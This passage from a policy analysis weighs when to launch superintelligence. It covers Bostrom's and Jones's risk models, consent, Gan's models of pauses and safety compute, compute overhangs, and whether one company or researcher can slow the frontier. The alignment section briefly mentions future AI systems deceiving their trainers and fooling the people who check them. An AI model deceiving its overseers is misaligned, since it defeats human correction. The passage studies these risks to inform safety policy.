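His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises people's expected quality-adjusted years of life if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

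x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left, so m₀ is 1/40. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life does not change, x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the medical forecast. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

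When a reader took the model to mean that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this wording would be misleading. The figure is only the level of risk at which launching immediately stops raising life expectancy, compared with never launching, under the model's assumptions. A patient who prefers an operation today to no operation may still prefer to wait for a better surgeon.

His next model allows for waiting. Safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

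t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | 5% of remaining risk removed each year | 10% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
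| 50% | 9 years | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work proceeds at a moderate speed. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Two people could therefore agree that the risk today is 20 per cent and that only existing people count, yet disagree about when to launch. The one who expected safety work to remove 5 per cent of the risk each year would launch now, while the one who expected it to remove 20 per cent would wait three years.

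The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than a third as many. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of them are young or middle-aged, so the deaths come mainly in later decades. With a transition risk of 10 per cent, a first year of delay must reduce that risk by about 2.2 percentage points to break even at Bostrom's rate, but by only 0.7 points at a rate of 0.75 per cent, which is close to what his daily figure implies. Using the lower rate also lengthens the best delay in the top row of the table, from zero to nearly five years if safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, and from 1.6 to 3.4 years if it removes half. For delays of decades,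 Bostrom's higher rate becomes more realistic, because the people alive today will be older.

### Patience, and priority to the worse off

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. One change is temporal discounting, which gives less weight to a year the further off it is. If superintelligence lengthens life without improving it, discounting favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life are distant while the danger is near. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the best wait from 9 to 15 years.

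If superintelligence also makes each year of life better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If a year of life after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, the best wait is about 8.5 years without discounting and 5.7 years with it. So whether patience makes someone want to launch sooner or later depends partly on how good they think life would be after a successful launch.

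Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra ten years less when they already expect to live a thousand. This makes a gamble for a very long life less attractive and makes the best wait longer, though not dramatically so at the values he takes from health economics research.

All these calculations give everyone's interests equal weight. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom expects that this would usually favour an earlier launch. Someone who is poor, ill or miserable has less to lose from a gamble and more to gain if it succeeds. Old and sick people also don't have time to wait for better odds. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, which could otherwise be a reason to wait.

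The answer changes if "worse off" means not yet having lived a full life. If a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer, the young have the most to lose, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this idea because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health, but it doesn't show whose claim is stronger when a policy that might save the old also endangers the young.

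The case for hurrying also depends on there being no other way to live longer. Bostrom considers a case in which people are confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Some readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is and leaves out cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but that longevity research has been slow and very few people choose to be frozen.

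He also writes that his analysis does "not on its own" imply support for any policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret projects or last far too long. He does tentatively suggest a short pause after developers have the capability but before they fully deploy it.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper, though he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own thinking about AI. He finds it strange that a philosopher known for defending the interests of future generations should leave them out. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way out, because readers will take away a case for rushing ahead, but Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

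Bostrom had much the same argument with other readers. He told them that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view whose parts are useful to study separately. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but the paper was already long. He added that several of his earlier papers had focused mostly on the impersonal view, and that this view is even further from how governments behave. When one critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, Bostrom replied that they spend much more on comforts for the present population and often leave debts to the next generation.

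Bostrom is right that philosophers can learn from studying one view at a time, and his title does refer to "existing people". But his comparison with surgery can mislead readers who skip the assumptions. When a patient dies on the operating table, the patient's children and country live on, whereas a launch that fails in the way he models leaves nobody alive. The comparison works only for someone who doesn't care about that difference, and many people who care mostly about themselves and their families also want humanity to continue.

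Someone with even a moderate concern for future generations could want a much longer delay than purely selfish people would, without adopting the impersonal view. One reader of the paper recalculated the best launch date on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the best wait rose from 9 years to about 22, and the risk at launch fell from 32 per cent to about 16.

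Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Someone might claim that people misunderstand their own interests, but he considers it unacceptable to act on that claim when doing so carries such a high chance of killing everyone.

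The paper does discuss one kind of preference, the wish to see relatives do well. An old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom answers that a young person might want an earlier one to save a parent, and that these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive. Nobody in either exchange had good evidence of what risks people would accept. In the same discussion, Barnett made a point similar to Bostrom's, citing falling birth rates as a sign that most people put their own families' living standards ahead of distant descendants. But people can have fewer children and still want humanity to survive.

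### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Bostrom's model is mainly about years of life. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with income and asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his basic model, each year of running advanced AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer but has a probability δ of ending human life. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

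growth rate ≥ δ × value of a year of life, in years of consumption

If the risk δ is 1 per cent, it is equivalent to losing 1 × 6, or 6 per cent of consumption. The growth is worth 10 per cent, so people should run the AI. If δ is 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, so they should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both values to illustrate the trade-off. In this model, whether people should use the technology at all depends on whether the risk is 1 or 2 per cent, and nobody knows the real risk that precisely.

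If the AI is worth running, people still have to decide when to stop. As they grow richer, another dollar adds less to their well-being, while the life they might lose becomes more valuable in comparison. With δ at 1 per cent, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
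|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are, so enormous wealth can justify an enormous risk. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's version with γ at 2, an average American is already at six sevenths of the maximum. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, so it would be irrational for that person to accept a one-off risk of death above about 14 per cent to get it.

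The value of γ is partly an ethical choice and partly a fact about people. Economists try to estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and take risks. Two economists who agree that policy should follow people's own preferences could still reach opposite conclusions about AI because they disagree about what those preferences are.

Jones also expects poorer people to accept more risk in exchange for growth, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their consumption, and would refuse even a 1 per cent risk. Both would face the same growth rate and the same risk, so no single pace would suit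 them both.

Jones makes an exception for life extension. Extra years of healthy life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. If AI greatly reduced mortality, people could reasonably accept large extinction risks even with a high γ. This explains much of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's bolder ones. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if both value wealth, health and survival in the same way.

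The basic model shows how much total risk might be worth taking for greater wealth, but it can't settle how fast to go because it treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once and gives no benefit to waiting. Yet a year of safety research that lowered the risk, δ, from 2 to 1 per cent could make it right to use an AI system that people should otherwise switch off.

### Consent and fairness

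Expected totals leave out who agreed to the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the extinction risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for exposure to a risk, not only for harm that actually happens. This matters most when people could not be compensated after the harm, as with extinction. They add that governments should apply the principle carefully, so that it doesn't discourage useful experiments.

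Compensation is still different from consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient and pay her afterwards, even if the operation was in her interest. Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper on timing for not discussing consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too strict, since it would amount to a ban. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

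Under Häggström's majority rule, the builders of superintelligence would have to wait until most people had agreed, even if it would add centuries to the average life. Barnett's point about patients who never agreed to a delay still has some force, because if every unwilling person had a veto, neither launching nor waiting would be permissible. The majority rule avoids this deadlock, but it leaves the minority exposed to a risk it voted against.

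It would also be hard to make the consent informed. A patient can ask a surgeon how many people die in similar operations, but voters deciding about superintelligence would hear wildly different estimates of extinction risk and have no past cases to check them against. People who agreed that consent was necessary could still disagree about which estimate to give voters, and about whether a vote based on the wrong one should count.

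Totals also leave out how harm happens. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could represent the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that if a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone raises average life expectancy, so does deliberately killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The reader added that the deliberate killing would at least leave some people to continue the human race. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, and that the killing would lead to extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived.

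Both answers rely on moral considerations that his model doesn't include. If those considerations count, others may too, such as a rule against exposing people to grave danger without asking them. Such a rule could forbid a launch that his calculations support. It could also forbid enforcing a slowdown through surveillance or force that people had not accepted.

Ideas of fairness can also conflict. According to Bostrom, the world's median age is a little over 30. Most voters in Häggström's poll could therefore expect to live for decades without superintelligence, and if they voted out of narrow self-interest, they would lean towards waiting for a safer launch. Giving priority to the worse off would usually favour launching sooner, for the sake of people who are too old or ill to wait.

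## What extra time would buy

Amodei believes extra time would make advanced AI safer, because researchers now have models worth studying. How much safer depends on safety productivity, the amount transition risk falls for each additional year of preparation, which nobody has measured. A short delay could prevent a catastrophe if safety productivity is high, but if it is zero, a delay would only lengthen the time people live alongside systems they still can't control.

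### What each kind of safety work lacks

A pause in vertical scaling gives safety research more calendar time, and more researchers and computing power if companies move them from capability research. It can't provide more capable models to study, because it delays their development. The table gives a rough judgement of what limits the kinds of work that advocates of slower progress mention most.

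| Kind of work | What it lacks most | How much people could do with today's models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers and computing power | A lot, but not on failures that only stronger systems show |
| Interpretability | Researchers and computing power | Most of it, though the methods may not work on stronger models |
| Testing | Calendar time, for trials that last weeks or months | All of it for existing models, but the results may not hold for the next one |
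| Outside auditing | Trained auditors and access to companies' records | Nearly all of it |
| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered disease | Calendar time, for repairs, trials and factories | A lot, though stronger models might find more weaknesses |
| Public deliberation | Calendar time | All of it, though people may not take a danger seriously before they see it |

Slower progress would help auditors even if nobody discovered anything new. METR's investigation of Anthropic took more than eleven weeks. If a company finishes a new model every 26 weeks and each audit takes 11, an up-to-date audit exists for 15 of those 26 weeks. If the company finishes one every 13 weeks, that falls to 2 weeks out of 13. More auditors could cover more companies, but they couldn't shorten a test that has to run for a month.

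Defences also take time to build, and money can only partly shorten it. Programmers have to fix security holes and users have to install the fixes, while vaccines need trials and factories. A pause would keep better models away from attackers during this work, though attackers would still have the models they use now. Public deliberation takes even longer. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is too short for a legislature to do much, whereas two years would always include an American congressional election.

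Alignment research is the hardest case, because some of it may not be possible until dangerous systems exist. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that the great majority of effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems much closer to posing a risk. He expected later systems to misbehave in ways that researchers could otherwise only imagine, such as deceiving their trainers. If he was right, a pause in 2020 would have achieved little, a view Amodei also held in 2023. A pause now could achieve more, but researchers would still have to guess about failures that no present system can produce.

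Researchers outside the AI companies lack strong systems to study partly because they don't have access to the companies' unreleased models. Giving them access would ease this shortage without anyone advancing the frontier.

AI systems may also do some of the alignment research themselves, which would make each month of a pause worth more. In the Anthropic project that Fist and Khan cite, models beat human researchers on a problem where people could measure performance, so the models could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a system will stay honest once it is capable enough to fool the people checking it. The Anthropic result doesn't show that the improvements would carry over to stronger models, or that people could rely on alignment research by systems whose own alignment is in doubt. It also doesn't show that automation favours safety overall,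 since the same models speed up capability research.

### The same pause with more or less learning

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models what a pause achieves when nobody knows how productive safety research is. A company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At any moment, the danger of a permanent loss of control is

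hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later danger. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, so by itself it increases the total danger from running systems and doesn't change the danger from the advances themselves. In this model, a delay can lower risk only by adding to S, unless it also changes how development proceeds afterwards.

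Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's example starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The group thinks a strict safety regime could lower that to about 40 per cent. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates the safety productivity needed to reach 40 per cent. Each month of research has to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger, a figure derived from the group's forecast and not from an experiment.

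The model's formula shows how much depends on what people do during the pause. The results below assume that the company then resumes development at its original pace.

| What happens during a 12-month pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Pause, but nobody learns anything | 76% |
| All computing power goes to customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of computing power | 40% |
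| Safety research also gets the half that capability research was using | 15% |

Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, which keeps the third row from being worse. Staff can learn by studying models already in use, for instance. The benefit of the pause is still only 18 percentage points, compared with 60 in the last row. Safety effort could easily fall in this way. A company with idle chips would want to rent them to customers, and governments and donors might lose interest in a danger that seemed to have receded. A rule that only forbids training wouldn't prevent either.

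Gan generously assumes that a year of safety research removes about 64 per cent of later danger. On a person-affecting view with a 10 per cent transition risk, a year's delay breaks even if it removes only about 7 per cent. Safety research could therefore be much less productive than Gan assumes and still justify a first year's delay, as long as the delay didn't create new dangers.

### Limiting both the danger and the delay

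Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap danger at about 5 per cent a month for the whole industry and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to guard against a rival taking the lead.

By the end of the period, the strongest system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development and 12 months of permitted delay. Both promises can therefore hold only if research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the system.

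Gan also finds a plan that would work. The company puts all its computing power into safety for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent.

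Customers, however, would get nothing for 30 months. The plan relies on the company quadrupling its computing power every year, which seems hard to do without sales. Gan lists as a limitation the assumption that computing power grows regardless of the rules. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder plan takes only 7.5 months of learning and loses 4.1 per cent of the value of services over five years, but still about half of their value over the first two.

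If a ceiling had no deadline, the length of the delay would depend on how well the research went. A company that slowed down just enough to stay under Gan's ceiling would need 12 months if research were as productive as assumed, 25 months if it were half as productive and 52 if it were a quarter as productive. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts America's closest rival four to eight months behind and says it would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. So if safety research went badly, a careful developer would lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful one, before it had made its systems safe.

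The ceiling also permits more danger than it seems to. If the risk stayed at about 5 per cent a month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe could reach 77 per cent without anyone breaking the rule. The plans that Gan tests have a much lower total risk because their monthly risk stays below the ceiling for most of the period.

### Safety work that needs no delay

Companies could speed up safety research by taking computing power from customers, without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to compare taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a regulator wants the largest reduction in risk for a fixed loss of services to customers.

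Suppose customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. At a constant rate, this raises the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to about 15 per cent. Giving up more of it early works better, because early knowledge protects every later system. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a version that starts with a lower risk. Every new level of capability still arrives on its original date. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

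Whether capability research should contribute depends on how much computing power customers could use once it ends. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the total, delaying that moment deprives them of a lot, and taking computing power from them during development is the smaller loss. If they could use less, slowing capability research is the smaller loss. A larger budget shifts the balance towards slowing capability research, because customers have less computing power left to give up.

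These results make extra time look less essential, but only for modest reductions in risk. A 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is still appalling. Computing power has diminishing returns in the model, so doubling safety research's share of it from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only a fifth. Giving safety research all of it, 20 times the usual share, speeds up learning by a factor of 2.7. Both papers make the same assumptions about these returns, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

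Companies seem to have room to do more safety research. Gan reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026, and that OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence. But some safety research also makes models more capable. Christiano's work on RLHF, for example, helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use.

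### Waiting to find out

Extra time can be useful even if nobody makes AI safer, because people may learn whether it is safe enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an irreversible step in AI would bring a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it isn't, and that people think there is a 60 per cent chance it is safe. Taking the step now is worth 2 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces both the gain and the loss by a tenth. If people were certain to learn the truth during that year, waiting would be worth 5.4 on average, because they would go ahead only if the technology was safe. Waiting is better than acting now as long as the chance of learning the truth is above about 6 per cent.

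*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) builds a general theory of such choices. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't undo earlier scaling. The company learns how the technology behaves at a larger scale by scaling it up, and learns about slower side effects as time passes. It may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants.

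The best policy in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level that changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then forbids the company from going faster. The company may go slower. If it does, it has usually learned something worrying or expects to learn more, and anything that worries a company willing to take risks should worry society at least as much. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. Under some further conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

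Their theory supports a limit that can rise or fall with the evidence, rather than a delay of a fixed number of months. It doesn't determine how strict the limit should be today, and it leaves out rival companies. It also assumes that somebody would act on bad news. If competition or politics would keep development going whatever people learned, the option to stop would have no value, and waiting would help only by giving people time to reduce the harm. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop laws or technical protections, but this gets harder the further the technology has scaled.

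People also learn by scaling up AI, so caution can come too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They revised the paper in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the kind of news that should tighten an adaptive limit.

### What happens when a cap ends

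Restraining AI development can lead to a sudden advance later if it creates an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as idle chips or known methods, that lets progress jump when the restraint ends. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains the AI boom as the result of an overhang. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the world had vast amounts of digital text. AI companies could use both almost immediately. By spring 2026 the spare capacity had largely gone. Demand for chips exceeded supply, and even four-year-old chips were becoming more expensive to rent. A cap on training could still create a new overhang.

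The size of the jump would depend on what the cap covers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing power owned by a leading company was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Suppose that this continues and that better methods make the same computing power three times as effective each year. Effective computing power, which multiplies the two, would then grow 6.6-fold a year without a cap. The table shows how much it would jump when a two-year cap ended, with the equivalent amount of normal progress in brackets.

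| Rule for two years | Chips keep growing 2.2-fold a year | Chip output frozen at last year's level | No net increase in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No larger training runs, but better methods allowed | 4.8-fold (10 months) | 2.1-fold (5 months) | No jump |
| No more capable models at all | 44-fold (2 years) | 19-fold (19 months) | 9-fold (14 months) |

In the first row, companies use better methods as they find them, so models keep improving during the cap and only unused hardware builds up. In the second row, unused methods build up too. The jump could be larger than the table shows if companies also devoted a bigger share of their chips to training once the cap ended. Epoch AI thought this shift could let training runs grow fivefold a year for a year or two, even while total computing power grew more slowly. Over two years, that would be a 25-fold increase instead of 4.8-fold.

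The jump could also be smaller. Researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale, so a strict cap would probably slow progress on methods. A company would need months to train a new model after the cap ended, and regulators could use that time to raise the limit in stages.

If chip output were frozen at last year's level, the total stock of chips would still roughly double in two years. Stopping any net increase in the stock would be a much stronger restraint. When that cap ended, the best systems would still be about ten months behind where they would otherwise have been. Companies couldn't catch up quickly, because Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Part of a temporary pause would therefore become a lasting delay. The cap would also make AI scarcer for ordinary users, who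 are already competing for computing power.

A pause on training alone would disturb the public least, but it would also let the most hardware build up. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and they could switch many of those chips to training on the day the pause ended.

The jump might not be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a case in which people learn nothing from a 12-month pause at the start, but the company's computing power keeps growing and lets it catch up afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent, because the company passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster and spends fewer months running systems it can't control. If the pause starts after about month 13, the risk rises, because the system the company keeps running is already dangerous.

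This surprising result depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. That seems doubtful, since a company that makes a year's progress in a month has less time to test each model and notice when something goes wrong. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add to the risk if rushing makes each advance much more dangerous. People who fear overhangs and people who dismiss them may disagree mainly about how much more dangerous a fast advance is than a slow one.

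### Early time and late time

The possibility of a jump leads to an argument for faster progress now. If restraint today would speed up later progress, moving faster today should slow it down, when extra time may be most useful. Christiano made this argument in his defence of RLHF, writing that holding back techniques that make AI useful would leave people underestimating it for longer and make change more abrupt when they realised their mistake. He also thought the world would be safer if the first training run to produce a transformative system cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, because slowing investment now would leave room for a faster increase later.

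In a later exchange with critics, he gave an example. Suppose that making AI look a year more advanced today brings later milestones forward by only half a year, because building chips, raising money and training staff take time regardless. Speeding up then loses a year of early time and gains half a year of late time. If late time is twice as valuable, the two cancel out. More generally, if a year's acceleration brings the later milestones forward by a fraction f of a year, speeding up is worthwhile when

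value of a late year ÷ value of an early year > 1 / (1 − f)

Speeding up is worthwhile only if late time is more than twice as valuable as early time when f is 0.5, and more than five times as valuable when f is 0.8. If f is 1, speeding up gains no late time, so it is never worthwhile.

The Gan model gives a value of f close to Christiano's guess. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start while its computing power keeps growing, it finishes the whole period only about 5 months late, which makes f roughly 0.4. But this result assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever happens to AI. Impressive models also attract investment that pays for more chips, which raises f. One reader told Christiano that ChatGPT had started a race worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that people were bound to discover how good language models had become, probably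 when GPT-4 came out.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that using up an overhang itself advances capability, and that a small push early in a period of exponential growth can bring disaster much closer. The first point is fair, but the second exaggerates the effect. On a simple exponential path, moving a year ahead today brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year. That would still defeat Christiano's argument, because f would be 1. A researcher at AI Impacts mentioned preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies that also suggests a high f, since a large advance seemed not to affect the later rate of progress. The data set was small, and the researcher still guessed that Christiano was right about the direction.

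Christiano thought that faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and was probably harmful by 2023. The argument supports going faster only while the dangerous period is still far off. If critical capability is only a year or two away, the valuable late period has already begun, and going faster would shorten it.

The Gan model gives less support to the idea that late time is worth more. There, a month of waiting reduces the total danger if

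knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of running the current system for the month

A pause is most valuable early in the period, when most of the danger is still ahead and the current system is fairly safe. Later, less of the danger can still be avoided and the current system is riskier. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, but even when Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the beginning, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage. Delaying the pause until models are stronger helps substantially only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as capability rises. The best pause then begins in about the tenth month and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

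Christiano believed that most safety work at that time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger, a much bigger difference than Gan tests. If he is right, the best time to pause could be later. But waiting risks starting the pause too late. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, and a pause that begins after about month 16 makes things worse. A regulator who waited for the most informative models would have only weeks to recognise that it was time to pause and do so, less time than METR needed to investigate a single company.

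## Who would do the slowing or speeding, and what that changes

Many people besides regulators can change the pace. An engineer can refuse to work on a model, a company can postpone a training run, and two governments can agree to restrict chips. These acts have very different effects because the best system anywhere sets the frontier. One company can therefore advance the frontier by itself, but slowing it requires everyone close enough to take the lead to hold back.

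### A researcher

Researchers can affect the pace of AI progress through their labour, knowledge and reputation. Someone who does a thousandth of the research at a leading company would delay it by at most nine hours a year by quitting, and by less if the company found a replacement. Progress at the frontier would hardly slow, and a rival would gain if it hired the person who left. Joining a company speeds up progress by a similarly small amount, though a few exceptional people have a much larger effect.

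People who share a fear of AI can still make different choices about whether to stay at an AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned in September and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing, stayed, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

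Researchers have more influence as a group, because companies compete to hire them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But a company gives up much less by copying a safety practice to attract staff than by slowing down.

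Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, not just recommend stopping it. They base this on the Toyota production line, where any worker may halt the whole factory without punishment. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. None of this requires anyone to slow down. It would show who could have stopped the work, but that person would still work for a company that loses customers by stopping.

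### A company

A company controls what it trains, how it divides its computing power, how it uses new models in its research, and what it releases. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its only close rival and stops improving its models for a year, while the rival continues at its usual speed. The table measures capability in months of progress at the rival's speed.

| Time since the stop began | Company that stopped | Rival | Frontier | Frontier if nobody had stopped |
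|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months (the stop ends) | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 18 months | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

Suppose a company six months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year while the rival continues at its usual pace. The frontier stands still for six months, until the rival catches up, and then advances six months behind its original schedule. The company that stopped ends the year six months behind the rival. If the new leader is less careful, the world could be in more danger than before. It can therefore be right for the world to slow down but wrong for one company to do so alone.

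On these assumptions, a company that stops delays the frontier by the length of its stop or its lead, whichever is shorter. A company that is already behind can't delay the frontier by stopping, unless the leaders slow down in response. Only a few months usually separate the American companies, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's six-week postponement was small compared with the race, Diario TI reported. But if the leader speeds up and makes six months' progress in three, the frontier advances straight away, and rivals that copy its methods may speed up too.

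Stopping is also expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out.

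### Two companies watching each other

The example assumes that the rival keeps going no matter what the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government intervention.

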